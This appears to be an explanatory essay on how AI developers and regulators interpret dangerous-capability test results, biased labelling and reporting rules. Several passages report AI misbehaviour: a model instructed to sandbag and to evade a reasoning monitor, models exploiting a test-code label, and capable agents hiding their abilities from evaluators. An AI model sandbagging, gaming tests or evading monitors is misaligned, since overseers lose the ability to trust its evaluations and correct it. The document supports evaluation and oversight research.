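Esposito and Zhang give an economic reason to expect too little spending on good tests. Everyone benefits from an accurate test, but its maker receives only part of the value. If the maker receives a fifth, it stops spending when another dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit to society. Esposito and Zhang don't measure the actual share. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which would weaken the link between a company and the people who test its models.

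### Do these tilts have a known size?

The accounting result requires a reader who knows the tilt. Esposito and Zhang's model makes the requirement easier to state for test scores:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random error

As with the firms in Heinle and Verrecchia's model, a reader can't subtract a bias that varies in ways the reader can't see.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the bias can vary widely. Changing the harness added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. For Astra, on a different set of games, it added between 36 and 81 points, depending on one setting. No fixed number of points or fixed percentage corrects all of these scores. The effect of METR's rule on cheating must also vary, because some models cheat much more than others.

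Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which test makers hide their tasks and scoring weights. Hiding them brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved scores further from it on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies.

Testers can measure some of these effects for a particular model. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses, and METR scored the same runs under three rules. Collecting new votes on Arena measures the effect of luck. These measurements take extra work for each model, and a regulator can't assume that the result for one model will apply to the next.

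Testers can know how much a score changed without knowing how much the detection and false-alarm rates changed. To estimate those rates, they would need results from many models whose level of danger was already known, and none of these evaluations includes such results. METR can show how much its rule on cheating changes Sol's time horizon, but not how many dangerous models the rule would cause it to miss.

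## What do AI developers publish, and what does the law require?

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, a document describing how it tested the model and what it concluded. For dangerous abilities, the developer decides whether the model has reached a threshold the company set beforehand. This requires interpreting the test scores, and the interpretation can be optimistic or pessimistic.

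### From laboratory questions to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define these levels of ability. In biology, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without human intervention.

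OpenAI's biology verdict starts from the hypothesis that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI measures this skill with four tests and compares each score with a threshold based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Line for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
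| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The last column is there because Astra refuses to answer some questions. The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. OpenAI counts all 16 as successes to get an upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. Doing the same here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra is above the line on two tests if refusals count as failures, and on three under either of the other methods.

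This is the opposite of METR's usual treatment of cheating, which counts doubtful attempts as failures.

OpenAI concluded from the three results that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this classification. It gives no formula for combining the four tests. It is considering dropping two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may be too easy for current models.

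For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting which variants of a virus's shell would assemble well, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI relied partly on versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests, which removes one source of low scores. The thresholds are less certain. OpenAI says those for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

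A low test score can be weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, and it scored zero. Someone who knew that exactly one candidate worked could score 20 percent by guessing, so the zero may reflect how Astra approached the task as much as what it knows about proteins. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test's software, which contained "single_true", that there was only one right answer.

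### "Cannot rule out", then Critical

OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capabilities in two stages. On 7 August, before releasing the model, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

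On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, OpenAI reports, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

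OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used software without giving it any ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

This is strong evidence, but the definition refers to "many" systems, and outside testers had more mixed results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader of the definition might have stayed with "cannot rule out", so the September verdict probably still leans somewhat toward assuming danger.

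The August announcement worked like the "inconclusive" box on the three-way form. If the only options had been "Critical" and "not Critical", a cautious company would have announced "Critical" in August, and readers would not have learned in September that the evidence had become stronger. OpenAI could report its doubt and still act as though the danger were real, because its choice of safeguards didn't depend on what it announced.

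### Doubt about chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. In its summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards in its products.

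For CB-1, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to give this kind of help because it is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" the same way. For CB-2, Opus 5.5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it still had the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 there. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made mistakes that a user without expertise would miss.

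Anthropic resolves doubt differently at the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and treats its recent models as though they do. It judged that the earlier Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

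The difference may arise because Anthropic already has safeguards for CB-1, so a false alarm there would change little for the company, while a false alarm at CB-2 might keep useful research tools from biologists. But missing a danger at CB-2 could also do far more harm, which is a reason for a more cautious verdict. Anthropic's actions are more cautious than its CB-2 verdict, because it restricts Opus 5.5's help with biology research that could be misused.

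Readers can't directly compare OpenAI's "cannot rule out" with Anthropic's "not crossed" because the two statements concern different dangers, and the companies also seem to need different amounts of evidence before they warn of a danger.

### The limits of a precautionary label

A precautionary classification, in which a firm counts a doubtful model as dangerous, is a pessimistic tilt that the firm chooses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). No outside rule fixed how much doubt called for stricter safeguards, and the company could have set a different standard for its next model.

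This kind of tilt stops being informative if every model gets the alarming label. The full pessimistic tilt in the break-in example was useful only because some models could still get a "safe" label. Anthropic treats six models that it released between July and October 2026 as CB-1, including Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model. The label alone doesn't show whether all six can really give the help that CB-1 covers or whether the tests are unable to clear any capable model.

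Anthropic also labels models by comparing them with earlier ones. Once it has treated a model as CB-1 despite doubt about whether it qualifies, it gives any model of similar ability the same label without having to resolve that doubt.

A negative verdict on one model can also support negative verdicts on others. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had not reached CB-2 partly because more capable models had not reached it, and it used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's weapons-related abilities. If the verdict on Opus 5.5 were wrong, the other two would lose much of their support, so the three verdicts are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The capability ranking behind this reasoning is also imperfect, since Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test involving RNA.

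### Tests that miss some of a model's ability

Unlike a precautionary label, poor elicitation tends to make a model look safer than it is. In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. When Google DeepMind recalculated one model's result on its AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

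*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September card, raises a similar concern. It agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but says one test, on designing RNA sequences, may have given the model too few resources. People could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. At the wages the review mentions, $150 to $250 an hour, each person's time cost $300 to $750.

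Cost is a rough way to compare people with models, and a bigger budget matters only if it would raise the score. The review suggests that Anthropic show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score levels off, the budget was probably large enough.

A model could also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI also had an automated monitor check the model's private reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol.

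OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But a 16-point drop like this one could change a verdict. It would lower Astra's score on unpublished lab protocols from 48 percent to 32 percent, below the 36 percent line.

A single system card can therefore contain both an optimistic bias from weak elicitation and a pessimistic bias from how the company treats doubtful results. The two might cancel out, but a reader who doesn't know the size of each can't tell whether the final verdict is too reassuring or too alarming.

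### Do the results support the verdicts?

Critics complained in 2025 that companies reported strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but did not explain what result would have put o3 over the threshold.

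Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that it didn't "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. Its published results came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

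One defence of such verdicts is that the tests are short and leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a long project. A model might beat experts on written questions and still be little use in a laboratory. This is a good reason to require very high scores before raising an alarm, but it also makes the tests weak evidence either way. A company that requires very high scores can still publish the threshold it uses.

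The 2026 reports do more to show roughly what results would change a company's conclusions, though readers can disagree with the thresholds. OpenAI gives a threshold next to each biology score and explains how it chose that threshold. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and that it would expect at least 85 percent from a model able to replace its research staff.

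OpenAI paused some of its work on the Astra model because of tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. The pause is a counterexample for critics who also doubted that test results would affect what companies did.

Other verdicts still depend on judgments that outsiders can't check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 verdict relied heavily on expert opinion, possibly from fewer than ten people, with only three assessing chemical weapons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based the verdict in its February 2026 risk report mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because models had outgrown most of the tests of autonomous work. Nobody can estimate a detection rate from a handful of opinions about one model, though those opinions may well have been right.

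Outside checks vary by risk. METR tested Anthropic's recent models for their ability to automate AI research, and SecureBio tested Astra's biology skills for OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

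Readers also need to check which edition of a card they have. On 9 September, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable in other situations. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong settings.

### Before and after safeguards

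Suppose one model could answer 80 percent of a set of dangerous questions but refuses half of those, while another could answer 40 percent and refuses none. If refusals count as failures, both score 40 percent. The first is much more dangerous if someone steals it or finds a way around its refusals.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish evaluation results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what could happen if the safeguards fail, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. The paper found that most companies reported only one kind. OpenAI published both for its o1 model, while Google published only the later results for Gemini 1.5.

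They also tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
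| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both columns. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally accurate in chemistry, but GPT-4o complied far more often. The last three models have similar results in the second column, although a stolen copy of o1 would probably be more useful to an attacker than a stolen copy of Gemini. Bowen and colleagues set arbitrary danger thresholds of 60 percent for accuracy and 20 percent for compliance, and present the exercise as a demonstration of the method rather than a safety assessment. The models are also old now.

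OpenAI and Anthropic published both kinds of evidence in 2026. OpenAI tested attempts to get around its models' cybersecurity refusals and reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its weapons tests without product safeguards and separately reports that Opus 5.5 refused 81 percent of harmful coding requests.

These figures are harder to combine than the ones in the table, because the companies measured ability and refusal on different tasks. A refusal rate also makes a model look safer than it is if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI's product filters should lower that chance.

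### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, test it against attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must keep records of its tests and results for the authorities, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them all. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

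The Act doesn't specify whether a provider should interpret a doubtful result optimistically or pessimistically. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because its safety chapter, published in July 2025, contains a safety margin and a minimum standard of elicitation. Providers may sign the code voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, providers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests failed to bring out a model's full ability. The code therefore requires providers to err on the side of caution, but each provider chooses the size of its margin.

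The 2016 accounting result doesn't show that such a margin makes reports more informative. A margin usually lowers the score that counts as too dangerous, and in the bell-curve example a lower cut-off made reports less informative at even odds. Providers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so the Office can adjust for them, but the public may see only a summary.

The code also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could achieve. Better elicitation catches more dangerous models without flagging more safe ones, so this requirement isn't a tilt. By Blackwell's standard, better elicitation improves reports for every reader, which a fixed-gap tilt can't do.

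Under another clause, a provider must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement addresses the main complaint about the 2025 reports.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

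SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly hid an alarming result could break this rule, but one that used weak elicitation in good faith might not, even if its report was equally biased toward reassurance.

The law sets no safety margin and no minimum standard of elicitation. A developer can decide for itself whether to count doubtful results as dangerous. If it writes its rule into its framework, readers know which way its evaluations lean. The developer must then follow the rule, and the state can penalise it for not doing so.

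New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state will be able to seek penalties for false statements. As in California, developers choose their own thresholds, so two companies could obey the law and still give the same ambiguous result opposite labels.

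## Would a required tilt improve AI evaluation reports?

Arden's model completed nine of the twenty practice break-ins without help and three more with hints. Brill's completed eleven, but its training data may have included the solutions to two of the tasks. The regulator could order both firms to settle such doubts in the same direction.

Nobody seems to have proposed or tested a rule of this kind as a way to make AI evaluations more informative. Dave and colleagues mention two related policies, a transparency mandate and a safety commitment that a regulator later checks, but only as possible extensions of their simulated market.

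The nearest proposals are for caution. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "highly conservative" danger thresholds, partly because testers can't always bring out a model's full ability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government-led project to build very powerful AI should require reports of a capability well before the risk becomes unacceptable. Both would move a cut-off, and moving the cut-off made reports less informative in the bell-curve example at even odds. But the second proposal is closer to a three-way report than to a tilt, because a project with a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for stopping sorts its models into three grades.

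### Do the theory's conditions hold?

In the break-in example, a full tilt raised informativeness by more than half. AI evaluations meet only some of the conditions this result depended on.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A report has only two labels | Mostly not | Developers already publish scores and verdicts such as "cannot rule out" |
| Firms label doubtful results inconsistently | Yes | Practice differs between companies, and between thresholds at one company |
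| Readers know the size of the tilt | No | Nobody has tested enough models whose danger was already known |
| Firms follow the rule equally | Unknown | No such rule exists, and firms' own rules are often vague |
| Readers allow for the tilt | Unknown for regulators, doubtful for the public | Experiments show that people correct only in part |
| The test can settle both danger and safety | Mostly not | Current tests are much better at showing an ability than at ruling one out |

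The inconsistency is a real problem, but fixing it doesn't require a common tilt. Suppose half of all firms call every doubtful model dangerous, and the other half call every doubtful model safe. A regulator who can't tell which firm does which faces average rates of 70 and 30 percent, the same as with the coin toss, and an informativeness of 0.040. A regulator who knows each firm's habit gets 0.0625 from every report, as much as a required tilt would provide. So when firms report on separate models, requiring each firm to state a labelling rule and keep to it would make the reports just as informative. A common tilt has an added benefit only when several firms report on the same question.

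Not knowing the size of the tilt is less of a problem with a full tilt than with a partial one. Under a full pessimistic tilt, the regulator can rely on a "safe" label without knowing how many models were doubtful, if the firms obeyed and the settled results are right.

Competing firms would comply equally only if they couldn't read the rule differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy on halting development at 25 percent. The developer had promised to delay or pause work "in the worst case" until it had contained a dangerous capability, but it hadn't explained what would count as containment. A rule requiring firms to report "dangerous" when in doubt would be just as vague unless it defined doubt.

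### The case for "dangerous unless the test settles that it is not"

The best argument for a pessimistic rule is that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes this argument about studies of how much a model helps people do harm, where the danger is a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold. It therefore recommends studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* makes the related argument that developers should have to show that their models are safe, whereas some evaluators treat a model as safe if they find no sign of danger.

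A pessimistic rule also gives firms a reason to improve their tests, because only a better test can clear a doubtful model.

The rule needs a definition of "settles". Suppose a regulator worries about any model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by five percentage points or more. A study estimates a rise of three points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of six to a rise of twelve. The firm could truthfully report "no significant difference", although the result is compatible with a rise of twelve points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test instead, which supports a claim of safety only if that whole range lies within limits chosen in advance. This study would fail the test, so the pessimistic rule would count the model as dangerous.

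Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, take a similar approach to the claim that a model lacks an ability. They ask how many trials, with how many successes, would justify concluding that the model's success rate is below a chosen limit. If a model failed all twenty of the regulator's break-ins, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate was below about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 failures in a row. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. They also describe a method that checks the results as they come in, which can reduce the number of trials by up to 40 percent on average when the ability is absent.

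Even 299 failures, enough to rule out bad luck, could still result from poor elicitation. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, a strict pessimistic rule would label every capable model "dangerous", and the regulator would learn nothing from the label.

### The case for "safe unless the test proves danger"

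The best argument for an optimistic rule is that tests are poor at ruling out danger. Suppose a test proves danger for 40 percent of dangerous models but can never prove that a model is safe. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, the possible forms score as follows.

| Label for unproven cases | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
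| All "dangerous" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 70% | 50% | 0.010 |
| All "safe" | 40% | 0% | 0.0625 |
| "Inconclusive" | 40% | 0% | 0.0625 |

The optimistic form does as well as the three-way report here because the test has only two outcomes, proven danger and everything else. Optimism and pessimism are symmetric in the accounting result, but not when the test is one-sided like this.

This imbalance is milder in Kaur's example of the 520 prompts. A clean test lowered the chance that the tester faced the worse of the two models only from 50 to about 44 percent, but one harmful output would have raised it to about 61 percent. As the harm becomes rarer, the regulator learns almost nothing from a clean test, but a single harmful output nearly doubles the odds. The imbalance reverses for more common harms, because the worse model may then be expected to fail more than once in 520 prompts.

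A rule requiring optimism also keeps alarms rare and believable, which helps if most models are safe or if rivals need strong evidence before they will pause.

The main weakness of an optimistic rule is that a poor test earns the same "safe" label as a good one. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 missed that GPT-4o was so eager to please that it affirmed some users' self-harm. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have complied by reporting the model as safe. Firms decide how thoroughly to test, so the regulator would be relying on effort that the rule discourages.

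The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a regulator can define a test that a safe model could pass and a dangerous one could not. If so, the pessimistic rule is informative and encourages effort. Otherwise, the pessimistic rule produces only alarms, while under the optimistic rule firms report whatever dangers they were willing to look for.

### Which breaches could a regulator catch?

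A regulator can check a firm's claim that its model can break into a network by asking for a demonstration. A failed demonstration is only weak evidence that a model can't, because the firm or the model may not have tried.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry, that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". The paper models a person who delegates work to an AI agent, not firms and regulators. The person knows neither what the agent can do nor what it wants. A more capable agent can pass any test that a less capable one can pass, and it can also fail on purpose, but a less capable agent can't fake a success.

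In one application, the person tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable agents have aims closer to the person's, they get more freedom and have no reason to hide their ability. The person can then do as well as if the agent's ability and aims were both known. If more capable agents have worse aims, the person would want to restrict them more, so they would pretend to be weak. The test is then useless, and the person can do no better than offer every agent the same permissions.

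A regulator that places tighter limits on models with dangerous abilities rewards firms whose models appear weak. Under the pessimistic rule, a firm is tempted to tick "safe" for a doubtful model, and under the optimistic rule, it is tempted to hide a proven danger. Both breaches understate what the model can do, so under either rule the regulator has to detect understatement, which is harder to expose than exaggeration.

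An inspector can disprove an understatement by getting the model to succeed. Suppose inspectors examine one model in five and, of those that have a hidden ability, bring it out in half. They will catch one false "safe" in ten, so to deter cheating, a fine would have to be more than ten times what the firm gains by it. Inspectors would also catch honest firms whose testers had missed the ability, and a fine that ignored the difference would punish bad luck as well as fraud.

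The other half of the asymmetry has exceptions too. A developer can make a model appear to have an ability on a fixed test by training it on the answers, which may have happened by accident with Brill's two tasks. A demonstration refutes an exaggerated claim only if the tasks are new to the model.

A firm can document how hard it looked for a capability, including how many attempts it made, what tools it supplied and who else tried, even though it can't prove that the capability is absent. A pessimistic rule would be easier to enforce if "settled" meant that the firm had completed a specified programme of testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved independent auditors to help detect it. It also suggests protecting firms from liability that arises from what they report, which would make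 it less risky for them to raise an honest alarm.

Stricter treatment in the future could also serve as a penalty. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the theory of Bergemann and colleagues to ongoing relationships, in which an agent's reports affect its later permissions. If this were applied to firms, a developer caught understating one model's abilities would face stricter testing of its next model. Tian also finds that fully disclosing what monitoring reveals may not be the best policy, because the way a designer uses evidence changes how the agent behaves.

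### Routine alarms and altered tests

Regulators usually pursue firms that report too little danger, so firms are free to report too much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how, after sesame disclosure became mandatory, more food products listed sesame as an ingredient because a penalty for over-reporting was less likely.

A pessimistic rule could have the same effect. If an alarm does a firm little harm, the easiest way to comply is to skip the test and label the model "dangerous". Suppose firms do this for half of their models, chosen at random. In the break-in example, the share of safe models that get a "safe" label falls from 40 to 20 percent, and informativeness drops from 0.0625 to 0.028, which is lower than with the coin toss. Alarms must therefore harm firms enough to make testing worthwhile, but greater harm also increases the temptation to cheat.

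The harm an alarming report does depends on who reads it besides the regulator. Some customers would avoid a model labelled "dangerous", while others would take the label as proof of a capable product. Rivals might slow down or speed up. The regulator could avoid some of these effects by receiving the reports in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment.

Firms could also obey the labelling rule but change the test. Under an optimistic rule, Arden could drop the tasks most likely to prove danger. Under a pessimistic rule that accepts repeated failure as proof of safety, it could choose break-ins too hard for any current model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to agree on capability thresholds while designing a test rather than argue about them during the evaluation. To prevent these changes, the regulator would have to set the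 tasks and the elicitation as well as the threshold, and those requirements would already make up most of a good reporting standard without any tilt.

### What readers do with a one-sided label

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reports an experiment on how people use information about the quality of AI systems. Each of the 330 participants decided whether ten skin marks looked cancerous, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

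The share of bad systems was three, six or nine in ten. At each level, fifty participants saw only the systems' names, and another fifty saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones. A seventh group of thirty participants faced nine bad systems in ten and also saw a rating of data quality, which identified the good system.

The accuracy label works like a report with a full optimistic tilt. A low label proves that a system is bad, but a high label leaves some doubt about whether it is good, and how much doubt depends on how common bad systems are.

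| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a system with a high label is bad | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 33% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The labels helped people choose better systems but didn't noticeably change how often they used one. Nine in ten systems were bad, so even one with a high label was a poor choice. Most participants would have earned more by answering every question themselves, but many kept delegating. They made use of the conclusive label but didn't allow enough for the uncertainty of the inconclusive one.

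Full information raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no information. But participants who could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time gave it only 57.7 percent of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average over the whole experiment.

Erlei and colleagues did not compare optimistic and pessimistic tilts, and their participants were members of the public choosing a product. A regulator's staff could do the arithmetic that the participants skipped. But customers also read published evaluations, and the result suggests they would not properly discount a doubtful label, which under a pessimistic rule is "dangerous".

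### Would another kind of report do better?

A fair comparison asks what each option would tell the regulator about doubtful cases, and whether a weak test could defeat it.

| Option | What it tells the regulator about doubtful cases | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required tilt | Nothing, but it keeps one kind of settled case separate | Weak or skipped tests, secret breaches |
| Three-way report | Which cases are doubtful | Weak tests, convenient definitions of "inconclusive" |
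| Range with stated elicitation | How doubtful they are, and how hard the testers tried | Errors that affect every run |
| Raw results | Everything the firm recorded | Tests the firm never ran, too few experts to read them |
| Outside evaluators | What a second team found | Limited access, dependence on the firm |
| Private or randomised tests | Whether a good score depends on knowing the tasks | Deliberate failure on every task |

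*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, already describes something close to the three-way report. It asks developers to state which scores would strongly suggest that a model has a dangerous ability and which would suggest that it doesn't. Scores in between are weaker evidence. Developers must also state whether they chose these ranges before or after running the test, which would expose a firm that changed them to suit its result. By Blackwell's standard, no tilted version of such a report would be more useful.

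Arden and Brill's regulator would learn more from a range than from a middle box. If each task is an independent trial, Arden's nine successes in twenty are compatible with a true success rate from about 23 to 68 percent, and Brill's eleven with a rate from about 32 to 77 percent. Both ranges include the 50 percent danger line, so the models are much harder to tell apart than their labels suggest. Arden could add that its count rises to twelve with hints, and Brill that its count falls to nine without the two suspect tasks.

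Raw results would let the regulator check all this itself, but some companies publish very little. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Amazon said it had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from its Nova models but didn't share the results. Firms often answer that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game a system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such claims can shield conduct that harms the public, and that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harms even where the concerns are genuine. Demanding every result could still discourage a firm from running revealing tests, as in Leitner and Yilmaz's banking model, unless the regulator also requires a minimum set of tests.

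Using outside evaluators is the only option in the table that directly addresses weak elicitation, because a second team may succeed where the firm's own testers failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer, as METR has done in pilot projects. What they publish could range from nothing to detailed findings. Publishing nothing makes developers more willing to take part, but it removes public pressure to fix what the evaluators find. One arrangement would give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text.

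### Tests that a firm can't predict

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that trains its model to score well and an evaluator that wants the model to do well at everything society needs. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and may neglect the rest.

If the evaluator instead keeps its tasks hidden and draws one at random, the developer does best by building a model that performs well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator knows. If the developer's guess about how likely each task is matches the task's importance to society, the model that is best for the developer is also best for society.

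Secrecy wears off as the developer sees more tasks. If there are N tasks in total and the evaluator reveals k in each round, the worst-case loss to society after t rounds is at most a fixed ceiling multiplied by:

kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks, the bound reaches half of the ceiling after 100 rounds if each round reveals four tasks, and after about 13 if each reveals 32. But shorter tests are noisier. For a model that succeeds half the time, the score's standard deviation is about 25 percentage points with four tasks and 9 with 32.

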